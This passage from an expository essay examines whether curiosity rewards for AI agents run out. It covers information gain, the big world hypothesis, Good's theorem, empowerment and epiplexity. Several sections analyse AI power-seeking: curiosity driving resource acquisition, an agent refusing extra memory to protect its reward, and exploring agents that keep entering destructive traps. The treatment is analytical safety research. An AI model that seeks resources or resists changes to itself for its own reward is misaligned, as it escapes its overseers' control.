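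All these figures assume that the agent keeps watching one unchanging signal. If it instead studies 1,000 unrelated phenomena, each with ten parameters, and makes 1,000 observations of each, it gains about 50,000 bits from a million observations, compared with 100 bits if it had stayed with the first. Its average gain stays at 0.05 bits per observation from one phenomenon to the next. This doesn't contradict the result of Bialek and colleagues, which is about how much the past of a single stream helps to predict its future. If the agent never returns to the first phenomenon, what it learned there won't help it predict anything it sees later.

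A curious agent can keep earning reward as long as it has a supply of new phenomena. The self-limiting argument therefore holds only if that supply runs out, or if reaching the next phenomenon eventually takes more effort than it is worth.

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, two reinforcement-learning researchers, argued in 2024 that an agent should not expect to exhaust a rich world. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarizes their big world hypothesis as the claim that, in many decision problems, the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment and can't perceive the whole state of the world or store the best action for every state. An announcement of a talk by Javed in *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), from the Canadian AI research institute Amii, adds that the agent could not represent the best policy even with infinite data.

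It may seem that a growing agent would eventually catch up. Javed and Sutton's answer is that the world becomes more complex as computers improve. Better computers allow sensors to capture more detail, so an agent that doubles its memory may also find itself with more to remember. Sutton gives another reason in an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The world contains many other agents, so it must be far more complex than the mind of any one of them. (Sutton and Javed have founded a company to build agents that never stop learning, so they have a commercial interest in the hypothesis as well as a scientific one.)

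*Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models this race mathematically, as a sequence of environments of growing complexity and a decision-maker whose memory grows with them. If memory grows faster than complexity, the world is small, and the loss of the best possible learner tends to zero. If memory grows at most as fast as complexity, the world is big. Under a further assumption, the learner's performance in a big world eventually gets worse even though its memory keeps growing. For instance, if memory doubles while the number of states quadruples, the learner has half as much memory per state.

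A big world can be finite, although Javed describes the world as infinitely big in the interview. A world with a thousand times as many bits as an agent can store is big for that agent but contains a finite amount to learn. A large world also doesn't have to exceed the agent's memory, since a short program may generate all of it, as with the digits of π.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* considers a rival view, which predicts that larger models converge on the same representation of reality. If so, an agent trained in ever larger simulators might learn the function that generates the real world. This would weaken the big world hypothesis, but an agent that knows the rules of a world may still not know its contents, just as a chess player who knows the rules can't tell where the pieces stand on a board in another room.

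### Agents inside their worlds

Javed and Sutton's hypothesis compares the size of an agent with the size of its world, and someone could always imagine a larger agent. A different argument starts from the fact that a real agent is part of its world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) points out that an agent larger than its environment can hold an exact model of it, but an embedded agent can't do so in any straightforward way. To model the world in every detail, it would have to model itself in every detail, and that self-model would have to be as big as the agent.

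Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalize this idea in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*. Their environment can run any program, and every small part of it obeys the same local rule. An example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its current color and those of its eight neighbors. The agent is a pattern in a finite region of such an environment. It has inputs, outputs and an internal state, and one rule updates the state while another determines the output.

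Such an agent, however large, is smaller than its environment because only the agent's states have a maximum size. If the agent runs long enough without new input, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself.

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose an objective for this agent, which they call interactivity. Write $b_{\text{past}}$ for everything the agent has observed and done, $b_{\text{future}}$ for what it will observe and do over the next $T$ steps, and $\mathbb K(x\mid y)$ for the length of the shortest program that produces $x$ when given $y$. Interactivity is

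$$\mathbb I_T=\mathbb K(b_{\text{future}})-\mathbb K(b_{\text{future}}\mid b_{\text{past}}).$$

Interactivity is high when the agent's future behavior is complex in itself but easy to predict from its past. Suppose the future behavior is a string of 1,000 binary digits. If they are all zeros, both terms are small and interactivity is near zero. If they are fresh coin tosses, both terms are about 1,000 and interactivity is still near zero. If they repeat 1,000 coin tosses from the agent's past, the first term is about 1,000 and the second is only the length of an instruction to copy them, so interactivity is nearly 1,000.

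The last case shows that interactivity differs from information gain, since an agent that replays an old random string learns nothing about its environment. Lewandowski and colleagues also distinguish the two because, unlike interactivity, curiosity based on information gain aims at an accurate model of the world.

### Two theorems and an experiment

Their first theorem relates the highest interactivity an agent can achieve to its capacity $C$, which depends on the size of its internal state. Up to constants, the maximum lies between $\alpha C$ and $C$, where $\alpha$ is a fraction below 1. They derive the lower bound by describing an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to search possible futures. The upper bound follows because an agent can't generate behavior more complex than itself.

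They conclude that an agent can always increase its interactivity by using more capacity. The two limits support this only for large increases in capacity. With $\alpha=0.1$, and ignoring the constants, an agent of capacity 1,000 can reach an interactivity between 100 and 1,000, and one of capacity 5,000 can reach between 500 and 5,000. These ranges overlap, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only when capacity grows more than tenfold.

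The proof of the upper limit also has a weak point, because it treats the agent as the source of all its behavior, while the definition counts observations as behavior too. A tiny agent listening to a repeating recording of a million random bits would have an interactivity of about a million over the second playing, although it could not have produced or stored the recording. The limit is much more convincing for an agent that observes only its own actions.

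The second theorem concerns a version of interactivity that a program can estimate. The agent has a predictor of its own future behavior. The estimate adds up the squared prediction errors of a frozen copy of the predictor and subtracts those of a copy that keeps learning. If the frozen copy's errors add up to 8 and the learning copy's to 5, the interactivity is 3. Under the theorem, finite capacity limits the agent, and an agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

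The second part follows almost directly from the definition. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies make the same errors and the reward is zero. If the policy stops changing, the predictor can master its fixed pattern of actions, and the two copies agree again. The theorem therefore describes an objective that rewards continual change, but it doesn't show that the world holds an endless supply of learnable facts.

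The experiment makes this especially clear because its world is empty. The agent observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers, and its policy computes each action from the previous one. At each step, the program uses the policy to plan the next ten actions and runs the frozen and learning predictors on them. The program then adjusts the policy to increase the difference between the two predictors' errors, takes one action, and updates the real predictor.

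Lewandowski and colleagues compared two kinds of policy network. Deep linear networks have several layers but only multiply and add, while ReLU networks also set negative values to zero between layers, which lets them represent far more functions. The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing waves that kept changing in ways the predictor could predict. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure.

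Larger linear networks did better. Widening the layers raised interactivity slightly, and adding layers raised it a lot but also made it oscillate more. Stacked linear layers can't represent anything that a single layer of the same width couldn't, so the extra depth seems to have helped by letting the network change faster as it learned.

None of the networks had more than four layers. The training method had to work back through ten planned steps, which made it behave as though the networks had 40 layers. Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability could partly explain why the ReLU networks failed. The results are weak evidence about nonlinear networks in general.

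A bounded learner's capacity can limit its learning reward even when its surroundings don't, so it may have a use for more compute in a world it hasn't exhausted. But the experiment also shows an agent sustaining a reward for learning with no outside world at all, so an endless reward doesn't prove that an agent will seek resources outside itself.

### Physical limits

The reachable universe is finite, so strictly speaking its novelty can run out. In *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002), Seth Lloyd estimated that the matter and radiation in the observable universe can hold about $10^{90}$ bits and could have performed about $10^{120}$ elementary operations since the Big Bang. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman argued that the accelerating expansion of the universe also limits how much information any civilization could process in the future, because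 distant regions move permanently out of reach.

These limits are too remote to restrain an agent in practice. An agent that learned a trillion bits every second for ten billion years would have about $3\times10^{29}$ bits, a negligible fraction of $10^{90}$. If the self-limiting argument relied on the size of the universe, an agent could expand by almost any amount before the limit took effect.

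How much an agent can learn depends much more on the form of the growth than on the fact that the universe is finite. Suppose, very generously, that an agent could make one observation for each of Lloyd's $10^{120}$ operations. With logarithmic growth, it would learn only about 2,000 bits about a ten-parameter signal, so the total has a low limit in practice even though it has none mathematically. With square-root growth, the total would be about $10^{60}$ bits.

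A smaller physical limit affects every learner with a full memory, which must either erase something or build more memory before it can store what it learns next. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, about $3\times10^{-21}$ joules at room temperature. One joule is enough in theory to erase more than $10^{20}$ bits, but continued learning always uses some energy.

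### New is not the same as learnable

Lloyd's figure is a storage capacity, and most of the states that could fill it would look like noise. A world can therefore keep producing new states without giving a curious agent anything to learn. Bialek and colleagues describe a gradual transition from learnable problems to unlearnable ones. As a problem becomes richer, the predictive information grows faster, until the learner is looking for too much detail. If the number of bins in the histogram grows in proportion to the number of readings, the readings per bin stay about the same, and the agent never learns the histogram's shape.

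Worlds also contain facts that are arbitrary but permanent, and the three learning rewards treat them differently. A beach might have a million stones, each equally likely to be black or white, independently of the others. An agent rewarded for information gain, with hypotheses that cover every arrangement, starts with a million bits of uncertainty and gains one bit each time it looks at a new stone. An agent rewarded for compression progress gains nothing from looking at the stones for the first time, because no description of the colors is shorter than a list of them. The learning-progress reward depends on how the designer groups the predictions, since a single predictor for all the stones never improves, while a separate predictor for each stone improves once.

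An information-gain agent could thus find almost unlimited reward in trivial facts, and once it has learned the ones nearby, it has a motive to travel for more. A compression-progress agent needs regularities it hasn't yet found. It would get no reward from a thousand more beaches like this one, but a single beach whose stones followed a hidden rule might reward it for a long time.

Such an agent must also judge how likely it is to find another regularity. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of shortening the description further falls exponentially as the stretch since the last success grows. If, for illustration, the chance halves with every unit of stagnation, it falls to about a thousandth of its original value after ten units. An agent that forecasts its reward this way will give up on material that has yielded nothing for a long time, sometimes just before it would have found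 another regularity. It may therefore behave as if its world were exhausted when regularities remain.

### Worlds that change and agents that forget

A changing world can renew the supply of things to learn even if the agent stays in one place. If the ten parameters took new values every 1,000 observations, the agent could gain about 50 bits from each new set, or 0.05 bits per observation, for as long as the changes continued. If they changed only once every million observations, the average would drop to 0.0001 bits per observation. If they changed at every observation, the agent would see only noise. Change sustains curiosity when it is slow enough for the agent to learn the current state of the world, but fast enough that the agent doesn't finish learning long before the next change.

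The entropy bound doesn't rule this out, because each change creates uncertainty that the agent didn't have before. The bound would apply only if the agent's initial uncertainty included every future value of the parameters, and that uncertainty is infinite if the changes never end.

Other agents are a likely source of such change, since they learn, respond and invent. Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's interview that what is going on in other people's minds matters to him and that no simulator could supply it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber, however, argue that other agents don't guarantee learnable novelty, because a group of agents teaching and challenging one another still has to judge which problems will lead to progress, just as a single agent does. But where other agents do supply such novelty, a curious agent would lose some of it by taking away the resources they run on.

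Finally, an agent with too little memory can go on learning in a world that never changes. Suppose that two rooms each take 10 bits to describe and the agent can store only 10. It learns the first room, overwrites it with the second, and has to learn the first again when it returns. If its reward is computed from its current beliefs, it can earn 10 bits per visit forever by alternating between the rooms, even though the world contains only 20 bits. The entropy bound fails here too, because it assumes an agent that never forgets. Schmidhuber's ideal agent, which keeps its whole history, couldn't earn the same reward twice.

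If extra memory let this agent store 20 bits, it would learn both rooms once and then earn no more reward, because it would have nothing left to learn. An agent that foresaw this and cared only about its reward would have reason to refuse the extra memory, unless the memory also let it learn about something beyond the two rooms.

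## What more sensors and more reach add to expected information gain

A free extra sensor can't lower an ideal Bayesian agent's expected information gain, so the agent never has reason to refuse one. But many sensors would leave the expected gain unchanged, so the claim that more sensors and more reach always raise it is only partly true. A forgetful agent, by contrast, may have reason to refuse extra memory.

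### What another sensor adds

Suppose the agent can already observe $O_1$, and a new sensor would also show it $O_2$. By the chain rule for mutual information,

$$I(\Theta;O_1,O_2)=I(\Theta;O_1)+I(\Theta;O_2\mid O_1).$$

This follows from writing the left side as $H(\Theta)-H(\Theta\mid O_1,O_2)$, then subtracting and adding $H(\Theta\mid O_1)$. The last term is the gain the agent can expect from $O_2$ once it has seen $O_1$. Information gain is never negative, so neither is this term. It is zero exactly when no value of $O_2$ would change the agent's beliefs further, which means that $O_2$ is independent of the environment given $O_1$. The same step works for each additional sensor.

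If an agent considers a yes-or-no statement equally likely to be true or false, one reading from a sensor that is right 90% of the time reduces its uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits on average, a gain of 0.53 bits. A second sensor of the same quality, with independent errors, agrees with the first 82% of the time, and the agent is then 98.8% sure. The other 18% of the time, the two readings cancel and the agent is back at 50/50. Together the two sensors provide 0.74 bits on average, so the second adds 0.21. A third would add 0.12, and the total could never exceed 1 bit, however many sensors the agent had.

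If the second sensor is only another display wired to the first, it adds no expected information gain, because an agent that has read the first already knows what the second will show.

Two sensors can also be worthless separately but valuable together. Suppose the first shows a random bit and the second shows whether that bit differs from the fact (the exclusive-or of the two). Either reading alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the fact is, so it provides no information. With both, the agent can work out the fact and gains the full 1 bit. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) gives this case as a counterexample to the idea that returns to observation always diminish. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) treats it as the standard example of information found only in a combination. An encrypted message and its key work the same way.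 An agent that already holds a thousand-bit message in an unbreakable cipher could gain a thousand bits from the key, which would be useless to an agent without the message.

Returns do diminish if the sensors' readings are independent of one another given the fact, as with the 90% sensors. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) reports that, when only a limited number of such sensors can be chosen, picking whichever one adds the most information at each step yields at least 63% of the information in the best possible selection. This method fails with the exclusive-or pair, because an agent that considers one purchase at a time values each sensor at zero and buys neither. An agent that plans two purchases ahead buys both. The example extends to any number of sensors, so nineteen can provide no information until the agent has the twentieth.

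How much a sensor adds also depends on how much time the agent has and how heavily it discounts future gains. If the first 90% sensor's errors are independent across readings, the agent can repeat the reading until it is practically certain. A second such sensor then speeds up learning but doesn't increase the total information gained, so it adds nothing for an agent with unlimited time and no discounting. A sensor for something the agent could never observe before, such as radio waves, can increase that total, up to the prior entropy.

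A new sensor can be informative even when the agent already knows the quantity it measures. The knowledge-seeking agent that Biehl and colleagues define is uncertain about how its sensor values depend on the state of the world, as well as about how the world changes. If it gets a thermometer that is equally likely to be accurate or to read five degrees high, and it already knows the room's temperature, the first reading gives it 1 bit of information about whether the thermometer is accurate.

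### More reach and larger menus

Reach gives the agent more plans to choose from. If $\Pi$ is the set of plans it has now, $\Pi'$ is a larger set that includes them all, and $G(\pi)$ is the information the agent expects to gain from plan $\pi$, then

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi'}G(\pi)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}G(\pi),$$

because the agent can always fall back on its old best plan. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, call this the Principle of Maximization.

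The agent with the lever and the lamp can expect 0.55 bits from its first two pulls. A longer arm could bring a second lever within reach, with its own lamp and the same even chance of being reliable. The best plan would then be to pull the first lever, pull it again if the lamp lights, and switch to the second if it doesn't, which raises the expected gain to 0.63 bits. An agent that looks only one step ahead would see no benefit in the longer arm, because its best next pull is worth 0.31 bits with or without it.

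The inequality requires that gaining the new options has no downside and that the agent can leave them unused. The second condition matters more for reach than for sensors, because an ideal reasoner can disregard a reading it didn't ask for but not an action it has to take. If having the longer arm required the agent to spend every other turn pulling a lever already known to be unreliable, the expected gain from two pulls would fall from 0.55 bits to 0.31. Even an unused option can violate the first condition, since neighbors who see the longer arm may start locking their doors.

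### Good's theorem

In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that a rational agent choosing an act never does worse, in expectation, by first making a free observation. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back through Leonard Savage's 1954 book on statistics to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

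Write $p(e)$ for the probability of each possible result $e$, and $U(a\mid e)$ for the expected utility of act $a$ given that result. Then

$$\sum_e p(e)\max_a U(a\mid e)\ \ge\ \max_a\sum_e p(e)\,U(a\mid e).$$

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best act for each result, while on the right it picks one act for all results. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the agent sees. In the earlier choice between an untested lever and a device that yields 0.8 per turn, the left side is 0.9 and the right side is 0.8.

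The sensor result is a special case. Suppose the agent's only action is to state a probability for each environment, and its utility is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the true one. Its best policy is to state its actual beliefs, which gives an expected utility of $-H(\Theta)$ without the observation and $-H(\Theta\mid O)$ with it. The difference is the expected information gain. In this sense, a curious agent is a decision-maker whose utility depends only on the accuracy of its beliefs, so any information about the environment raises its expected utility.

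The value of sensors can follow a quite different pattern when an agent has a goal other than gaining information. Krause and Guestrin point out that an agent may need several observations before it is convinced to change its action. Say a bet on the yes-or-no fact wins 10 if the fact is true and loses 190 if it is false, so the agent needs to be more than 95% sure to accept it. One 90% sensor is worth nothing to this agent, because it would not bet after either reading. Two are worth 3.1, because it bets when both read "true", so it wants both sensors or neither. The curious agent gains 0.53 bits from the first sensor and 0.21 from the second, so it wants the first one most.

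Good's proof needs several conditions, which Ahmed and Salow list to question them. The observation must take no money or time and forgo no opportunities. It must not affect the events that determine whether the agent's acts succeed. The agent must maximize expected utility, update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and know beforehand that it will do both. The observation must also settle which one of several mutually exclusive results is true.

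Destructive measurements fail the second condition, as when someone unrolls a brittle scroll to read the first lines and ruins the rest. Failures of the last condition are harder to notice. In Ahmed and Salow's example, a clock has no markings and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the position to three neighboring directions, but the person can't tell which three, because they could then infer that the hand is at the middle one. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the person becomes two-thirds confident that the position is even, which is wrong, and the same error occurs in reverse when the true position is even. Someone offered a bet that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar for correctly guessing odd or even should decline it and avoid looking at the clock, because looking would lead them to take the bet and lose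 every time.

The information-gain formula would reward an agent here for a glance that always misleads it. Confidence moves from 1/2 to 2/3, so an agent rewarded only for what it learns about odd and even receives 0.08 bits. The formula measures how far beliefs move, and whether they move toward the truth on average depends on how the agent updates. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that their account of what the glance reveals is controversial, but it isn't obviously wrong, and robots do have blurry sensors.

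The theorem can also fail for agents that dislike risk in ways expected-utility theory rules out. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, which assign a fact a range of probabilities rather than a single number. Wheeler summarizes the usual Bayesian reply that all such exceptions involve a hidden downside to learning. Counting that downside leaves the agent with an ordinary trade-off.

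### How extra inputs can slow a bounded learner

Extra sensors often slow a bounded learner down by giving it more to process. Suppose a robot predicts whether a lamp is on by keeping a separate tally for every combination of sensor readings. The lamp depends on one switch, so with a single sensor on that switch the robot needs two tallies. With ten more on-off sensors unrelated to the lamp, it needs 2,048. If each tally takes 100 observations to fill well enough, and all combinations are equally common, the robot now needs about 205,000 observations instead of 200. Its error eventually falls by the same amount, but this takes 1,024 times as long, so the average learning-progress reward per step is about a thousandth of what it was.

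An exact Bayesian learner that knew the lamp depended on one of the eleven inputs, but not which one, would have only $\log_2 11\approx3.5$ extra bits to learn. The sensors are the same in both cases, so the robot's trouble comes from its learning method, which can't ignore irrelevant readings.

Extra reach causes a similar problem in planning, because the number of plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent with four possible moves has 4,096 six-step plans, while one with eight has 262,144. In one set of simulations, Cohen and colleagues had agents plan six steps ahead using 1,200 random samples. With a budget of that size, doubling the moves spreads the samples over 64 times as many plans, and the agent may well choose a worse plan than before. The larger-menu inequality is about the best available plan, which such an agent isn't guaranteed to find.

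Reasoning errors can also make a worthless sensor look valuable. Ahmed and Salow mention 1989 work by John Geanakoplos on how Good's theorem fails for agents that process observations badly, for example by forgetting or by taking signals at face value. Suppose an agent treats the duplicate display as an independent second sensor. After two matching readings, it is 98.8% sure of a conclusion that is right 90% of the time. It also expects to gain 0.21 bits from a display that adds no information, so, unlike an ideal reasoner, it has a motive to collect duplicates.

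### Information without control and control without information

More reach often means more power over the surroundings, and this makes it easy to confuse a reward for learning with empowerment. In Biehl and colleagues' formulas, the two rewards are different pieces of mutual information:

$$\text{empowerment}=\max_{p(a)}I(A;S),\qquad \text{expected information gain}=I(S;\Theta\mid a).$$

Here $A$ stands for the agent's actions, $S$ for a later sensor value and $a$ for a given action or plan. The maximum is over ways of choosing the actions.

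An agent in a room with ten switches, each connected to a lamp it can see, knows the wiring and can produce any of 1,024 patterns. Its empowerment is 10 bits, and its expected information gain is zero because it already knows what each switch does. In an observatory with a fixed telescope, under a sky that could be any of 1,024 equally likely arrangements of stars, the agent's first clear look gives it 10 bits of information. Its empowerment there is zero because nothing it does changes what it sees. An agent that seeks only empowerment would therefore choose the room, while one that seeks only knowledge would choose the observatory.

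Control does increase expected information gain when learning requires experiments. If the agent doesn't know which of ten switches works which of ten lamps, there are about 3.6 million possible arrangements, or 21.8 bits to learn. The agent can work out the entire wiring in four settings of the switches by giving each switch a different on-off sequence. If it could only watch switches that nobody touched, it would learn nothing. Once it knows the wiring, the switches provide no further information gain, although they still give it 10 bits of empowerment.

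An agent can also gain power without gaining knowledge. Ahmed and Salow describe someone who programs a computer to place a bet according to what a coin is made of, which the computer can detect but the person may never learn. The bet is better because it depends on the coin's material. An agent pursuing a task would want such a machine, but an information-gain agent would get no reward unless the machine also reported what it had found.

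Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that curiosity leads directly to power-seeking. An agent can seek power because it is driven to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open, they say, even when power brings no immediate gain in external reward. In their conclusions, they extend the concern to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of intellectual curiosity.

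Their mathematics concerns Self-AIXI, an idealized agent that predicts its own behavior instead of searching through every possible future as AIXI does. They add a term for the gap between the agent's current policy and the optimal one, and rearrange the formulas to give

$$\text{variational empowerment}=\text{empowerment}-\text{policy gap}.$$

As the agent learns to act optimally, the gap shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude from this that a universal agent maximizes empowerment. But closing the gap raises variational empowerment only to the level the agent's situation allows. An agent in the room with ten switches would end at 10 bits, and an agent in a cell with one switch and one lamp would end at 1 bit. Both would have closed the gap completely, and nothing in the derivation gives the second agent a reason to leave its cell. Hayashi and Takahashi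 add that getting more reward often requires reaching states with more control. This is plausible, but it is the familiar instrumental motive.

The step from empowerment to curiosity is weaker still. Hayashi and Takahashi treat empowerment maximization and curiosity-driven exploration as the same thing. In their example, an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and partial knowledge, and another with fewer actions and less information. The first region offers more control and more information, so the agent's choice can't show which of the two motivates it. The two motives conflict in the choice between the known room and the observatory, where an agent rewarded for information gain gives up control to learn more. Hayashi and Takahashi describe their results as primarily conceptual, report no experiments, and assume unlimited computing power and memory.

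A curious AI scientist could still cause harm. If it needs a particle accelerator, it has a reason to want one, along with the money, land and electricity to run it. The agent wants the switches for the same reason, which lasts as long as there is more to learn from the experiments.

### Reach into dangerous places

Some things that come within an agent's reach can destroy it. A theorem by Cohen and colleagues about agents that try everything applies to such cases. It has two conditions. The first is that the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any computable environment it eventually does as well as possible from its current position. An agent stuck in a pit where nothing helps counts as optimal, because no policy would do better there. The second condition, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, is that the agent cannot attain near-maximal reward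 forever.

Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible if some recognizable situation recurs forever, and from that situation a plan of fixed length has at least a fixed chance $\varepsilon$ of causing the event. The theorem is that, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call that loss incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose every means of destroying itself without losing most of its other abilities too.

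For the proof, suppose the agent tries a plan only five times. Some computable environment matches the real one so far, but there a sixth try would bring maximal reward forever. To be near-optimal in that environment too, the agent has to try again, and the same argument applies after every later try. Each try carries a risk of at least $\varepsilon$. If the risk is 1% per try, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500.

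This conflicts with the condition that made extra reach harmless. The larger-menu inequality assumes that the agent can leave new options unused, but an asymptotically optimal agent cannot. If a dangerous place comes within its reach and stays there, the agent will keep entering it. BayesExp, Inq and a third agent based on Thompson sampling (which repeatedly picks one environment at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were the true one) behave this way even where the No Heaven Assumption fails. The general theorem is slightly weaker for BayesExp and Thompson sampling, whose rewards approach the optimum only on average over time. For these two, it covers only dangers that recur at a steady rate. The result does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI can stop exploring.

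Cohen and colleagues tested the three exploring agents on a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap, with a reward of −30 on every step after the agent fell in. All three explored until they fell into a trap. A fourth agent, Mentee, explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to gain more information that way. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than the other three agents and its mentor, while handing over control on about 7% of its steps. An agent entering unknown territory wouldn't have a mentor who knew where every trap was.

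A pure knowledge-seeking agent has no external reward, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and it has no reason to repeat a plan that can't teach it anything more. How much danger it accepts depends on what it has left to learn. Suppose a cave offers 2 bits but has a 10% chance of destroying the agent before it learns anything. If the agent could still learn 50 bits elsewhere, going in now would lower its expected total from 50 bits to $0.9\times52=46.8$. If only 10 bits were left elsewhere, going in would raise the total from 10 to 10.8. A patient agent would do better still by entering the cave only after learning everything else.

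## What more compute adds to what can be learned

An ideal Bayesian agent already knows everything its data imply, so a reward for information gain gives it no reason to want a faster processor, though it may have a use for better sensors or a longer arm. But bounded learners may want more compute even when they have plenty of data.

### The data processing inequality

Suppose an agent has data $X$ that bear on an unknown fact $W$. From $X$ it computes $Y$, by averaging, sorting, simulating or any other procedure, possibly with some random numbers thrown in. The data processing inequality states that

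$$I(W;Y)\le I(W;X),$$

so $Y$ can't carry more information about $W$ than $X$ did. The proof takes the information in $X$ and $Y$ together and uses the chain rule to split it in two ways:

$$I(W;X)+I(W;Y\mid X)=I(W;Y)+I(W;X\mid Y).$$

The agent made $Y$ from $X$ alone, so $Y$ contains no information about $W$ beyond what $X$ provides, and $I(W;Y\mid X)$ is zero. The inequality follows because $I(W;X\mid Y)$ can't be negative. An ideal agent's expected information gain from doing the computation is also $I(W;Y\mid X)$, so it is zero.

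Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this fits the practice of machine learning badly. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level by training only against itself. The rules of chess take a few hundred bytes and the training algorithm is short, yet the finished network has tens of millions of parameters. By Shannon's measure, or by the length of the shortest program that could reproduce the network, AlphaZero learned almost nothing. With unlimited compute, the network would be unnecessary, because a short program could find the best moves by searching every line of play to the end.

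Factoring 8,633, the product of two primes, is a smaller example. An ideal reasoner knows both primes as soon as it sees the number, so it gains no information by working them out. A bounded learner might start by treating each of the 24 primes up to 89 as equally likely to be the smaller factor. By trial division it finds that $8{,}633=89\times97$ and gains $\log_2 24\approx4.6$ bits without observing anything new. If its designer computes information gain from the learner's actual beliefs, the learner gets a reward for doing arithmetic, and a faster processor brings that reward sooner. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI in fundamental physics, likewise distinguishes what data contain in theory from what a learner can extract in practice.

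Compute can also replace observations. Suppose there are 100 switches, and a lamp lights whenever an odd number of the switches in a secret subset are up. A learner that stores each random setting and its result as an equation can solve for the subset after a little over 100 settings, using about 10,000 bits of memory. Finzi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Raz that a learner whose memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of switches needs exponentially many examples. An agent with too little memory could therefore gain far more from extra memory than from faster observations.

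### Structure and apparent randomness

To measure what a bounded learner can get out of its data, Finzi and colleagues introduce epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity. They start from the kind of description length that compression progress uses and add a time limit. Among all programs $P$ that can assign a probability to the data $X$ within $T$ steps, they pick the one that minimizes

$$|P|+\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

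Here $|P|$ is the program's length in bits, and the expectation is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. $P^\star$ is the program that minimizes the sum of the two. Its length $|P^\star|$ is the epiplexity $S_T$, which measures the structure available to the learner. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy $H_T$, which measures what still looks random to the learner.

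In the earlier example of 1,000 sensor readings, the learner found a 120-bit rule and needed 286 bits to record the exceptions. If no program within the learner's time limit gives a shorter total description, the readings have an epiplexity of 120 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 286 bits. A thousand fair coin tosses have almost no epiplexity and 1,000 bits of time-bounded entropy, while a strictly alternating string has almost none of either.

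Raising the time limit can't increase the total $S_T+H_T$, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. Any fall in the total is compression progress, so an agent rewarded for such progress is no worse off with more time to compute, provided it can find the better program.

The time limit also affects what counts as noise. Finzi and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the output of a secure random-number generator is almost entirely time-bounded entropy for any efficient learner without the secret seed. This holds even though a short program produces the output. An agent therefore cannot learn some regularities, even with the most powerful processor it could realistically build.

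Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how far the prediction loss is above its final level at each point in training, which is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss on noise stays at 1 bit per observation, the area is zero. If the learner masters a trivial pattern and its loss falls steadily from 1 bit to 0 over 20 observations, the area is 10 bits. If the loss falls steadily from 1 bit to 0.4 over 10,000 observations, the area is 3,000 bits. Long, slow improvement produces the highest estimates, and it would also keep a learning-progress reward going the longest.

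The loss-curve method rests on a heuristic. A more rigorous method trains a student network on data that a teacher network generates, and counts the bits needed to keep the student close to the teacher. It usually takes two to ten times as long and gives a figure several times smaller, but the two methods largely agree on which datasets contain more structure. Neither would be easy to use as a reward. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), which trains networks on an approximation of epiplexity, notes that neither method naturally supplies a signal for each batch of training data that takes little compute.

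### Three rules for a row of cells

Finzi and colleagues tested their measure on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change color according to a rule. The rule sets each cell's next color based on its current color and those of its two neighbors, and there are 256 such rules. The researchers applied one rule 48 times to rows of 64 cells, then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the final row from the starting row.

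An ideal reasoner that considered all 256 rules equally likely would have at most 8 bits to learn, whichever rule was the true one, and could then compute every later row exactly. The networks' results varied much more:

| Rule | Loss during training | Structure | Apparent randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly and levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Doesn't fall | Almost none | Maximal |
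| 54 | Keeps falling with more compute | High | Medium |

Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern. Rule 54 produces gliders, small patterns that move along the row and collide in regular ways, so a network can keep improving by learning more about them. An agent rewarded for learning would soon have nothing left to learn from rule 15 and would treat rule 30 as unlearnable noise. It could keep earning reward from rule 54, and more compute would let it earn more.

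Rule 30 looked like noise only because the task was too hard for these networks. In another experiment, which applied the rule eight times instead of 48, a transformer learned to predict the result as well as possible. It still had trouble working backward from the result to the starting row.

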